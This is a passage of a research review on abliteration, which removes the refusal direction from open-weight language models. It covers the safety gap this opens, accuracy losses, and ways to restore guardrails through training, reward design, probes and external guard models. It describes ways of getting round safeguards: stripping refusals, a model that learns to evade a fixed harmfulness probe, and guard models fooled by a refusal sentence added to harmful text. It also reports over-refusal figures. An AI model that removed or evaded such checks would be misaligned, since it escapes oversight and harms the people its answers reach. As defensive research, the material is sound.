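The small gain in task score from removing one direction is also doubtful, because the same method lowered the scores of all three Qwen models in a pilot with 26 of the prompts. The largest model's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53.

A small increase in projection strength can make a model much less safe. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers to one of six harmful requests at one strength and to all six at the next strength up, with no improvement in its task score. Removing four directions left unsafe compliance at its original level, which suggests that the choice of directions also matters, but Isaac and Gervais do not explain why this approach worked better.

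Their scoring rules count an answer as unsafe if the model describes a procedure without refusing, whether or not the procedure would work. A very small model may comply with a request for help with an attack but lack the knowledge to give useful instructions, so its unsafe-compliance score can overstate the danger.

### Why model size matters

Researchers at FAR.AI developed a measure that combines willingness and knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, they estimate a model's effective dangerous capability, E, by multiplying two numbers:

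$$E = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance}$$

$$\text{safety gap} = E_{\text{after removal}} - E_{\text{before removal}}$$

Accuracy is the share of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that the model answers correctly. The questions are generally harmless, but they test knowledge related to weapons and attacks. The researchers check which of the four answer letters the model assigns the highest probability, so they can measure its knowledge even if it would refuse to answer. Compliance is the share of a separate set of about 1,100 openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

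The table gives E for biology in Meta's Llama 3 family, calculated from the rounded published figures. The last column is for models fine-tuned on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers.

| Model size (parameters) | Original | Refusal direction removed | Fine-tuned to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
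| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| 405 billion | 0.03 | not tested | 0.68 |

FAR.AI's researchers conclude that the safety gap widens as models grow, which is true overall but not for every increase in size. With the refusal direction removed, the gap is 0.73 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.66 for the 70-billion-parameter one, because the larger model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests before the removal. The capability that remains after removal rises with every increase in size, and that matters more to anyone deciding whether to alter a large model.

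The main cause of growth in E changes with model size. Between 1 and 8 billion parameters, compliance after removing the direction rises from 67% to 98%, and accuracy rises too. Above 8 billion, compliance can hardly increase, so further growth in E comes from greater knowledge. An organisation that has to alter a model can therefore limit the danger by choosing the smallest one that does the job well.

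The court altered the same Llama 3.3 model that appears in this table. FAR.AI's edit raised the model's compliance to 99% or more in all three subjects, compared with 55.5% on HarmBench after the court's edit. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they fit the evidence from the public altered version that a stronger edit leaves much less protection.

FAR.AI's tests also include a case of accidental damage from fine-tuning. FAR.AI trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, and its compliance with the dangerous biology requests rose from 0% to 86%. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a worst-case risk assessment of an open-weight model has to include the harm the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The Llama result suggests that the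 assessment should cover well-meant fine-tuning too.

E is only a rough estimate because it assumes that a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless multiple-choice ones. If the model does worse on the dangerous questions, E overstates the risk. The study also covers only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

### What happens to accuracy

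The court's altered Llama kept most of its measured ability. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic subjects, fell from 81.3 to 80.6. Its scores for common sense and following instructions changed by half a point or less. Three judge models rated its translations between 0.01 and 0.09 points lower on a five-point scale, but their ratings were too coarse to detect subtle errors.

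The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The altered Llama's score fell by 7.1 points, to 64.4. Arditi and colleagues' edited models also lost accuracy most consistently on this test. The drop matters less for translation, where the facts are in the source text, than it would if clerks asked the model about the law.

FitzGerald and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, because they measured accuracy at many strengths of edit. They report relative changes, so a fall from 50 to 49 counts as a loss of 2%. On that scale, the court's loss on TruthfulQA was about 10%. These are the results for six edits of their military model, from weakest to strongest:

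| Veterans' questions answered (%) | Military tests (% change) | General tests (% change) | TruthfulQA (% change) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29.6 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −6.9 |
| 69.5 | −2.0 | −2.3 | −13.0 |
| 88.2 | −7.1 | −3.8 | −15.8 |
| 93.1 | −14.3 | −5.6 | −17.3 |
| 92.8 | −21.7 | −7.7 | −21.0 |
| 82.7 | −34.2 | −10.3 | −21.8 |

The researchers' main result is the second row, which shows an average loss of 2% on military tests. TruthfulQA scores fell well before scores on the other tests, so they may be a useful early warning. Raising the share of questions answered from 69.5% to 93.1% multiplied the average military loss by seven.

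The averages also hide large differences between subjects. One of the stronger edits left the score on a test for combat medics unchanged but lowered the score on a test about the C-130 transport aircraft by 16.2%. FitzGerald and colleagues read some of the new mistakes and found no clear pattern. The heavily altered models reasoned at the same length as before but reached wrong conclusions more often. Outsiders can't easily check the military results because the tests are private.

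Whether a 2% loss is worth accepting depends on how often the model refused in the first place. Lower accuracy affects every request, but only requests that the model used to refuse can benefit. Let q be the share of a team's requests that resemble the veterans' questions, and suppose that the model originally answered all the others. The edit produces more correct answers overall if:

$$0.98\,\big[(1-q) + 0.695\,q\big] > (1-q) + 0.03\,q$$

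This holds when q is above about 3%. For the edit after which the model answered 93.1% of the veterans' questions, the threshold is about 16%. The calculation is only a guide because it assumes that accuracy falls equally on all requests and that the refused questions are no harder than the rest. An organisation can estimate its own q from the random sample of ordinary work it needs anyway.

### How much depends on the model and the tool

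The same kind of edit can greatly reduce accuracy in one model and barely affect it in another. FitzGerald and colleagues also tested the public abliterated version of Gemma 3 12B. Its scores fell by an average of 12.3% on general tests, including 18.2% on grade-school mathematics and 27.8% on a set of very difficult questions. Their own military model showed no significant loss on the same mathematics test, however strong the edit.

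Gemma's losses are surprising because the edit shifted its other predictions so little. Heretic selects for small shifts on the theory that they do little damage. Young's 2026 results also count against that theory. Young adapted one method to the rescaling in Gemma and OLMo models and kept the same limit on the shift. The adapted method removed more refusals, but average ability fell by 21.4 points in Gemma 4 31B and 8.1 points in OLMo 2 32B. Some public edits did much better. An altered Qwen3.8 27B refused only 1.4% of the harmful prompts, and its average ability changed by less than one point.

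An earlier study, *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), tested whether four abliteration tools would run on 16 models. It reports accuracy before and after abliteration for only three of the models and three of the tools (Heretic, DECCP and ErisForge). The mathematics scores are from GSM8K, a set of multi-step grade-school word problems.

| Model | MMLU, Heretic (points) | Mathematics, Heretic (points) | Mathematics, DECCP (points) | Mathematics, ErisForge (points) |
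|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | −0.5 | −4.5 | −1.0 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −1.6 | −18.8 | +1.5 | −0.4 |

Changes in mathematics scores range from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, both in the same model. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain could easily be chance. The loss is far too large to be explained by that error, although Young ran each edit only once and another run might have produced a smaller loss.

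Young ran each tool with its default settings and reports the remaining refusals only for Heretic. The other tools may have preserved accuracy in mathematics partly by removing fewer refusals, so it is too early to conclude that Heretic is the worst tool. A fair comparison would adjust each tool until the models refused equally often and then compare their accuracy.

### Would a more careful edit avoid the loss?

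An informal test of this question on TruthfulQA compared the original Qwen3.5 27B with two altered versions. One was a popular public version from huihui-ai, which removed a direction taken from a fixed layer and describes its own method as crude. The other was made with the more careful procedure of Arditi and colleagues, which tries many candidate directions and rejects those that disturb answers to harmless prompts.

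Poor implementation explained very little of the lost accuracy, though the tester had expected it to explain about three quarters. On one way of scoring TruthfulQA, the crude version lost 7.0 points and the careful version lost 6.2. On another, they lost 5.8 and 5.0. The careful version removed refusals more thoroughly, refusing none of 39 harmful requests, while the crude version refused seven.

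Testing one careful edit on one model can't show that the accuracy loss is unavoidable. The careful version also removed more refusal than the other version, so it might have lost less accuracy if both had refused equally often. Choosing carefully among simple differences of averages may not help much, but a better way of finding the direction can, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed with a specially trained direction.

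Some loss may remain even then, because the signals a model uses to refuse dangerous requests may overlap with those it uses to reject popular falsehoods.

### Why a stable MMLU score is not enough

An unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that an edit did no damage, though developers of altered models often cite it. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model doesn't have to write a long answer or carry out a calculation in which one early mistake ruins the result. After the Heretic edit, Yi 1.5 9B lost only 1.6 points on MMLU but more than a quarter of its mathematics score.

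The same problem affects other multiple-choice tests. When FAR.AI's researchers fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama to comply with harmful requests, its accuracy on the multiple-choice biology questions stayed at 73%, but its score for written answers to harmless trivia questions fell from 93% to 70%. Removing the refusal direction lowered the trivia score by one point.

MMLU also averages over many subjects, most of them far from anything a model would refuse. The court's Llama lost ten times as many points on TruthfulQA as on MMLU. Fafuła points out that such tests also don't detect changes in decisions. An organisation needs to compare the original and altered models on its own tasks, using written answers that its staff can check. The tasks should include subjects close to those the original refused.

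A stable MMLU score does not measure safety either. An edit that preserves a model's knowledge probably also preserves the knowledge that could help an attacker. In FAR.AI's tests, the altered Llama 3.3 answered the multiple-choice biology questions with the same accuracy as the original, but it complied with 99% of the dangerous biology requests, compared with 18% for the original.

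## Training new guardrails into the model

An organisation that has weakened a model's refusals can train new ones using imitation of good answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning, the same methods developers use. The hard part is deciding what the model should refuse, then writing examples that teach it to refuse those requests without refusing many others.

Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 is the best-documented case of replacing one set of limits with another, but Microsoft started from a model that still had its safety training. Studies that start from models deliberately stripped of their guardrails are smaller and have mixed results.

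### Writing the policy

A policy sorts requests into those the model should answer fully, those it should answer within limits, and those it should decline. Suppose a criminal court wants an assistant for translations and summaries. In these invented examples, each permitted request has a near-identical partner that needs a different reply:

| Permitted request | Near-identical request | Reply to the near-identical request |
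|---|---|---|
| Translate the threatening letter in this exhibit into French. | Write a threatening letter in French like the one in this exhibit. | Forbidden: decline in one sentence and offer to translate the exhibit. |
| Summarise how the burglar in this judgment entered the house. | Explain how to enter a house the way this burglar did. | Forbidden: decline and offer to summarise the judgment. |
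| Summarise the arguments for and against this appeal. | Decide whether this appeal should succeed. | Limited: set out the arguments and leave the decision to the judges. |
| Summarise the psychiatrist's report on the defendant. | Diagnose the defendant from this psychiatrist's report. | Limited: give the psychiatrist's findings without adding a diagnosis. |

The policy should also define a good answer to a permitted request. For this court, that means a complete answer, as explicit as the source and without a warning. Without this definition, the people who write the training examples will each apply their own taste, and the model may learn to soften some passages.

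In every row, the two requests need different answers. A boundary that depends only on the user's stated purpose is much weaker. A clerk might ask for every detail that identifies a witness to remove them before publication, and someone else might want the same list to find the witness. Both requests have the same answer, so anyone can get it by giving the acceptable reason. The court has to control that risk by limiting who can open the file.

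OpenAI made a similar change to its own policy on illegal activity. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, whether the model should answer used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the answer would make harm materially easier. The model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed instructions. If a user states a plan to hurt someone, the model should still decline to give even information it would otherwise provide.

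### Examples on both sides of the boundary

Near-identical pairs keep the model from learning that a phrase such as "threatening letter" is a reason to refuse. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tested this on publicly available "uncensored" models, which other people had already altered to stop refusing.

They began with harmful training requests and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents, for example, became a request about opening the cabinet legally. Before retraining, an uncensored Llama 3 refused about 4% of these harmless versions. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all the harmless versions. Even when harmless examples carried four fifths of the weight in training, it refused 71%.

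The researchers then compared two sets of harmless examples to train alongside the refusals. One contained about 22,000 general instructions, and the other just 248 examples built from the harmless versions. These are the results for the uncensored Llama 3:

| Test | Before retraining (%) | With 22,000 general examples (%) | With 248 near-identical examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.6 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
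| Harmful requests answered (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |
| Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, refused | 10.0 | 96.0 | 56.0 |
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database questions refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| General conversation requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |

Both versions became far safer, but the one trained with general examples was useless because it refused nearly every maths problem. The near-identical examples mostly fixed that, but the model still refused more than half of the hardest cases, which were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The researchers write that their method brought refusals below the starting level, but their own figures for this experiment show that it did not.

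After reinforcement learning with the same 248 examples, the model refused only 18% of the harmless lookalikes, but it answered 25.3% of the harmful requests in SorryBench. All these rates come from phrase matching, so they miss deflections. The failure with general examples is so extreme that it may partly reflect poorly chosen training settings. Even so, a large number of harmless examples doesn't guarantee a sensible boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers.

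An organisation can check its pairs in the way that Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, checked theirs. They required each harmless request to share enough words with the request it was based on:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of different words in both requests}}{\text{number of different words in either request}} \geq 0.5$$

The two requests about the threatening letter share seven words out of 13 in total, so J is 0.54 and they pass. Son and colleagues also checked that six models refused the requests that should be refused and answered the others. They started with 600 candidate pairs and ended with 213 usable groups, so an organisation can expect to discard many of its first drafts. Although they built these groups to study refusal rather than train it, the same checks suit training data.

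The examples must also cover every language staff use. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that, during development, the model reliably refused some content in English but produced it in Yoruba, Telugu, Burmese and other languages. Microsoft added harmful requests in those languages to the training data, which closed much but not all of the gap. A Swiss court would need its boundary pairs in at least German, French and Italian.

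### Choosing the form of a refusal

Most safety training uses large collections of risky requests paired with refusals. *Oyster-I* (2025) criticises this approach for ignoring differences in intent and severity. Risky questions can come from a scientist analysing a drug, a distressed parent considering an unsafe remedy for a child, or someone trying to make a chemical weapon, and each needs a different reply.

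OpenAI's alternative, called safe completion, gives the model three options. It can answer fully, give general guidance that leaves out the dangerous detail, or decline with a brief reason and a useful alternative. The model first learns from examples of all three. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer by multiplying its helpfulness, h, by its safety, s, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \times s$$

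The following scores are invented, for a request about how thieves steal cars:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with advice on protecting a car | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Broad overview of common methods | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Overview with some risky detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The broad overview receives the highest reward. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward, so training pushes the model away from refusing whenever a more useful safe answer exists.

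OpenAI compared safe-completion training with ordinary refusal training in two models that differed only in their safety training. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times per prompt. The safe-completion model was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on clearly harmless or clearly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think these extra failures were mostly minor.

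Its safe answers were also more helpful. On a four-point scale, the gain was slight for harmless and ambiguous requests and more than one point for malicious ones. The scoring explains part of the larger gain. A bare refusal scores one point and a reply with concrete, appropriate alternatives scores three, so a model can gain two points just by refusing more constructively.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, gave similar verdicts on 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. This is good evidence for the method in a general chatbot, although OpenAI was testing its own method.

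The reward also affects tone because it gives higher scores to explanations, cautions and alternatives. Refusals should therefore become less curt but probably longer. Some of the cautions may be the disclaimers that court staff want to remove, and OpenAI's comparison did not measure unwanted warnings.

The middle option, general guidance without sensitive detail, is a particular problem for a court. It is a sensible answer to a question about car theft, but it evades a request to summarise a stabbing. The court should therefore train its model to either answer faithfully or refuse openly when it translates or summarises, and to keep limited answers for requests such as deciding an appeal.

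### Penalising both kinds of mistake

If training only punishes harmful answers, a model can score perfectly by refusing everything. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) describes a reward that treats both unsafe compliance and unnecessary refusal as defects. Microsoft trained this model from scratch rather than rebuilding an altered one, but the reward design could work for either.

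Each training request has a target: refuse, refuse in part, or do not refuse. Judge models then score three things. One score records whether the answer breaks the safety policy. Another compares the answer with the target, so a needless refusal loses points just as help with a severe request does. The last covers style. In sensitive conversations about self-harm, for example, the model should acknowledge the person's difficulty without moralising. In simplified form, the reward is:

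$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\min} & \text{if the answer breaks the policy} \\ w_1 E + w_2 S + w_3 Q & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

E is the match with the target, S is style, Q is general quality, and the w values are weights.

Microsoft's rule always gives a policy violation the lowest possible reward, while a needless refusal can keep some credit for style and quality. Microsoft chose this rule because a simple average let well-written unsafe answers score well. In an audit, 87.8% of the answers that broke the policy received at least 3 from the model that scored general quality. OpenAI's formula is more lenient, since a very helpful answer with a minor violation can still score higher than a bare refusal. A court with a few absolute prohibitions might prefer Microsoft's rule for those and a graded score for everything else.

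The evidence for Microsoft's design is weaker than OpenAI's controlled comparison. On Microsoft's internal test, its model balanced safety and helpfulness better than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five of eight categories of harm. But the two models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this result how much the reward contributed.

A small organisation can use the same idea without reinforcement learning by giving every training and test example a target and counting mistakes in both directions. If it uses a judge model, it should first check that the model will assess harmful material, because safety-trained models often refuse to. *QA-LIGN* (2025) avoided this problem by using an uncensored Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, and also used that model as the starting point for retraining.

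### Keeping other abilities, and the order of training

Safety training can gradually weaken skills that it doesn't exercise. In the last stage of training MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft AI kept a small share of science, mathematics and coding problems in the mix, because performance on complex reasoning otherwise declined slowly. The court's equivalent would be ordinary translations and summaries, including civil and tax cases that no model would refuse. Isaac and Gervais found that such examples can also weaken safety, so the organisation needs to measure both skills and safety after each change to the mix.

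The proportions depend on whether one counts examples or text. In an earlier stage that combined three specialised models into one, general helpfulness and safety data made up 33% of Microsoft's training examples but only 2% of the text, because worked solutions to technical problems are much longer. Microsoft found that balancing the number of examples was important, and the imbalance in text did no apparent harm to safety.

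Order can matter too. Son and colleagues trained three models to decline two kinds of request: questions they could not answer reliably, and requests that were unsafe. An organisation will usually want both. The researchers tried each order, as well as mixing all the examples together:

| Training | Maths score: Llama 3 8B / Qwen2.5 7B / Gemma 2 9B (%) | Harmless prompts refused: Llama / Qwen / Gemma (%) |
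|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.5 / 62.6 / 47.6 | 26.4 / 35.3 / 82.8 |
| Knowledge, then safety | 66.6 / 70.1 / 51.8 | 15.2 / 18.2 / 32.4 |
| Safety, then knowledge | 35.3 / 60.2 / 45.3 | 74.8 / 65.8 / 84.2 |
| Both together | 52.3 / 61.6 / 46.3 | 16.0 / 22.4 / 35.8 |

All three models did better when trained on knowledge before safety. Training on safety first nearly halved Llama's maths score and greatly increased needless refusals in Llama and Qwen. Son and colleagues suggest that this order suppresses answers in general before the model can learn to be selective.

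A simpler possible explanation is that whichever training stage came last had the stronger influence. Knowledge training alone cut Llama's maths score to 42.3% and raised its refusals of harmless prompts to 59.6%, while the safety examples came from a data set designed to reduce needless refusals. If so, it would be better to finish with examples that correct over-refusal, whatever the earlier stages were.

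After training in the better order, knowledge then safety, Llama refused 69.4% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 95.4% after the reverse order. It refused every unsafe prompt in another set after either order. An organisation should test both orders on its own model.

### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft retrained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and released the result, MAI-DS-R1, in April 2025. Perplexity had already altered the same model to make R1 1776. Microsoft's goals were to answer questions on topics that R1 blocked and to reduce harmful answers (Hassan, Chakraborty et al., *Introducing MAI-DS-R1*, 2025).

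Microsoft replaced one set of limits in R1 with another through a single programme of further training, without first stripping out the model's safety training. The case therefore shows that a developer can reduce one kind of refusal while increasing another, but not that retraining can repair an abliterated model.

The training data combined about 350,000 examples on blocked topics with 110,000 safety examples, about a quarter of the total. For the blocked topics, Microsoft collected keywords, turned each into several questions, translated the questions into various languages, and used R1 and its own internal models to generate answers and written reasoning. Because R1 helped write these answers, its political slant could pass into the training data unless someone removes it. The safety examples came from a public collection called Tulu 3 and taught the model to handle unsafe requests and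 others it should not carry out.

Microsoft then compared three models on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages, and on 320 harmful requests from HarmBench:

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked-topic prompts answered | About 45% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
| Satisfaction with the answers | Less than half of MAI-DS-R1's | About three quarters of MAI-DS-R1's | Highest |
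| Harmful content on HarmBench | At least twice MAI-DS-R1's | At least twice MAI-DS-R1's | Lowest |

The 45% figure follows from Microsoft's statement that MAI-DS-R1 answered 2.2 times as many prompts as R1. The two retrained models differ by about seven prompts out of 3,300, so they are effectively equal on that measure. They differ mainly in safety. In Microsoft's tests, MAI-DS-R1 produced less than half as much harmful content as the other retrained model, both in its final answers and in the reasoning it wrote beforehand. It also did better in nearly every category of harm.

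Microsoft reports in the model card that MAI-DS-R1 performed on par with R1 on general reasoning and knowledge, and that R1 1776 did markedly worse than the other models on a test of mathematics in Chinese. Retraining a model on politically sensitive subjects can apparently damage an unrelated skill.

Microsoft ran all of these tests, including those on its competitor's model, and used an internal language model to score satisfaction. That score measured whether an answer was relevant to the question, not whether it was true or politically balanced. Microsoft does not report whether it kept the test topics out of the training data, so 99.3% may overstate how well the model handles new topics. The reported tests also don't measure how often MAI-DS-R1 refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, which matters because the model was trained on 110,000 examples of safety and non-compliance.

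Microsoft's sample answers show how the tone changed. When asked for the pros and cons of population control, R1 praised the Chinese government's policies, while both retrained models listed arguments on each side. Microsoft attributes R1 1776's lower satisfaction score to "templated responses", but the two retrained models used almost the same template in this example.

When asked how to steal certain cars, R1 1776 wrote that theft is "illegal and unethical" and then described the methods. MAI-DS-R1 began with a refusal, then explained the cars' weaknesses in less detail and suggested precautions. Its response is close to OpenAI's idea of a limited answer, but a test that detects refusals by matching phrases would count it as a refusal.

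Microsoft's approach may suit an organisation better than removing refusals first, because the model has safety training throughout. The court could train the original Llama on faithful translations of violent passages and on its new boundary pairs at the same time. Wuhrmann and colleagues did not report testing this, so the court would have to test whether it removes enough refusals.

### Restoring safety after deliberate removal

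Going back to the original weights would restore protection against harmful requests, but it would also bring back the refusals that obstructed legitimate work. Restoring only the protection is harder. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, the retrained Llama 3 became much safer but refused over half of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, restored refusals by editing the weights instead of retraining. Their method is roughly abliteration in reverse:

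$$W' = W + \alpha\, s\, \bar{w}^{\top}$$

W is a set of weights that adds to the model's activations, s is a safety direction of length 1, w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For a typical input, the edit pushes the activations towards refusal.

They tested it on four Dolphin models, which their makers had trained to ignore safety. The models' refusal signal was too weak to measure, so the researchers temporarily added a system prompt telling the models to reject harmful requests. They calculated the direction from the activations, edited the weights and removed the prompt. When they calculated the direction without the prompt, the edit made three of the four models less safe than before.

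| Dolphin model based on | Safe replies to harmful requests, before → after (%) | Unsafe compliance on HarmBench, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.5 → 46.0 | 62.8 → 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.0 → 86.0 | 52.8 → 20.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 → 100.0 | 54.7 → 47.2 |
| Mistral 24B | 64.4 → 92.0 | 43.8 → 28.4 |

The Llama 3.1 8B version gave a safe reply to all 550 requests in one set but complied with nearly half of those in HarmBench, so one safety test isn't enough. The edited models almost never refused ordinary instructions, and their scores on general tests barely changed. However, Abu Shairah and colleagues did not test harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where over-refusal is most likely. They present the edit as a supplement to other safeguards, including external guard models.

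*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the court's situation. The researchers used probes to retrain a version of Llama 3 8B that had been abliterated with Heretic, the tool used in the Swiss court study. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, in this case to detect harmful content. At each step, the model wrote answers, the probe scored its activations, and training shifted those activations towards what the probe classified as harmless. A separate penalty discouraged changes to ordinary answers.

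With a fixed probe, the model learned to avoid detection while remaining harmful. When the researchers kept updating the probe, harmful content fell sharply, and they could choose versions that kept at least 95% of the model's general ability. The restored safety largely survived another round of abliteration.

But at most 1% of the resulting model's replies to harmful requests were open refusals. Many others changed the subject, contained no usable content or broke down into garbled text. One reply to a request about making a bomb was a recipe for chicken fajitas. The recipe is harmless, but a court or hospital could not rely on a guardrail that works this way. A user who asks for something forbidden should get a clear refusal, and a user whose legitimate request the model misinterprets needs to know that something has gone wrong. Adding examples of good refusals to the training might help,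 because the probe's score does not show what a good reply looks like.

Some damage may be easier to repair. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that training on a single safe example restored safety in models fine-tuned on harmful examples, without making them less useful. This result may not apply to damage from abliteration. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the original model's refusal direction into the weights of a fine-tuned one. This may work only after mild changes, since Kabir and Tiganj recovered almost no refusals when they restored the direction in models they had fine-tuned on harmful answers.

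None of these experiments started with an organisation's own legitimate task and checked that the model could still do it after the guardrails were rebuilt. A court that rebuilds its model therefore has to check this itself. It should test the original, altered and rebuilt versions on the same difficult court passages, new boundary pairs, harmful requests unrelated to its work, and routine translations. None of these prompts should appear in the training data. If the rebuilt model refuses as many court passages as the original did, the court has gained nothing from altering it.

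## Guardrails placed around the model

An organisation can also leave its altered model permissive and use other software to control who may use the model, which requests reach it and which answers reach the user. This doesn't change the weights, so it avoids the new over-refusals that retraining can cause. But anyone who gets hold of the weights can run the model without that software.

### One request through the layers

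Suppose a clerk at the criminal court opens a case file and types "Write a threatening letter in French like the one in this exhibit", which the court's invented policy forbids. The court could put six layers around its model:

| Layer | How it works | Effect on this request |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Only staff assigned to a case can open its file | None, because the clerk is assigned to the case |
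| Rules for the user's group | Clerks may translate and summarise but not draft letters | Stops it if the software offers only those two tasks |
| Guard model on requests | Classifies each request before it reaches the model | Probably stops it, because it openly asks for a threat |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions in every conversation | May stop it, but a model with weakened refusals may write the letter anyway |
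| Guard model on answers | Classifies each answer before it reaches the clerk | May stop it if the guard also reads the request |
| Log | Records the user, the request, the answer and each decision | Can't stop it, but shows afterwards who asked |

This request is easy to stop because it is blunt. If the clerk instead asks for a translation "with the recipient's name updated", the request looks like a permitted task and will probably pass the first guard. A translated threat and a new threat are almost the same text, so the second guard can distinguish them only by comparing the answer with the exhibit. If it checks the answer alone, it has to block both or pass both, and blocking both recreates the over-refusal that the court wanted to end.

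Ready-made guards could obstruct much of the court's work in the same way. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* defines violence as content that depicts "death, violence, or physical injury", which covers any faithful summary of a stabbing. Another category covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18, a subject the court can't avoid. The court could switch these categories off or raise the score at which the guard blocks, but the guard would then miss some answers it should block. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes a guard whose default thresholds come from the company's internal tests. Customers can set their own thresholds, but they may have to recalibrate them when Mistral updates the guard.

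The system prompt is the easiest layer to add, but its effect on an altered model is uncertain. A single sentence in the prompt halved refusals in the court's experiment, so prompts can loosen a model. Making an abliterated model stricter may be harder, because projection removes the refusal signal whether it came from the request or the system prompt. The prompt may still have some effect, as it did in the Dolphin models, though those were fine-tuned rather than abliterated. An organisation should therefore test its system prompt with requests the prompt forbids before relying on it.

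Access control does not depend on how a request is worded, so an outsider cannot get past it by rephrasing. It does not prevent misuse by insiders who already have permission. Logs help with this, but only if someone reads them. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance*, on child sexual abuse material, recommends linking every upload to a user and sending users' reports of harmful content to a monitored queue. The court's logs would contain the same confidential details as its case files and need the same protection.

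### Comparison with trained guardrails

| | Around the model | Trained into the model |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | Staff edit a rule or prompt, then test it | Staff write examples, retrain the model, then test it |
| Audit | The log can show which rule blocked a request | The weights contain no readable rule |
| Delay | Guards take time to check requests and answers | No separate check |
| Running cost | Guards process every request and answer | Almost none after training |
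| Tone | Usually a fixed message, an error or a blank reply | Can explain the refusal and offer an alternative |
| Copied weights | All of the protection is lost | Refusals remain until someone removes them |

Most of the delay comes from checking answers. The software can hold back the whole answer until the guard has checked it, or show the text as the model writes it and risk showing something the guard later blocks. Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict take longer.

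A small guard adds a modest amount of computation. The computation needed per piece of text is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, so an 8-billion-parameter guard needs about a ninth as much as the court's 70-billion-parameter Llama.

A filter that blocks an answer is usually less helpful than a model that refuses well. A trained model can decline to write the threatening letter and offer to translate the exhibit, while a filter may return nothing, like the blank replies in the military study. The court can write a message for the filter to show instead, naming the rule and the person to contact. The message would give every user the same explanation without moralising, but it couldn't address the details of a request.

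The biggest weakness of guardrails placed around a model is that someone who copies the model gets it without them. Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, describes an experiment in which Anthropic abliterated GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The original scored about 90% on three public tests of refusing dangerous requests, and the altered version scored 3%, 2% and 12%. Someone who copied a permissive model from an organisation's servers might have something similar to the altered version. If the model had been trained to refuse, they would have to remove the refusals first, but that might not take much work.

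### Guard models that trust refusal wording

A guard model can pass a harmful answer because the answer contains a refusal. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) traced this weakness to some guards' training data. In one training set, 10,651 of the 21,286 answers to harmful requests were refusals, and all of those were labelled "unharmful". In another, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled "harmful". A guard trained on such data can score well by treating refusal wording as a sign of safety, without checking the rest of the answer.

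The researchers tested nine guards from six families. They took 282 harmful answers from a public test and added a stock refusal sentence to each, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tried three such sentences and measured how often at least one of them changed the guard's verdict:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\text{harmful answers flagged at first but passed with a refusal sentence}}{\text{all harmful answers}}$$

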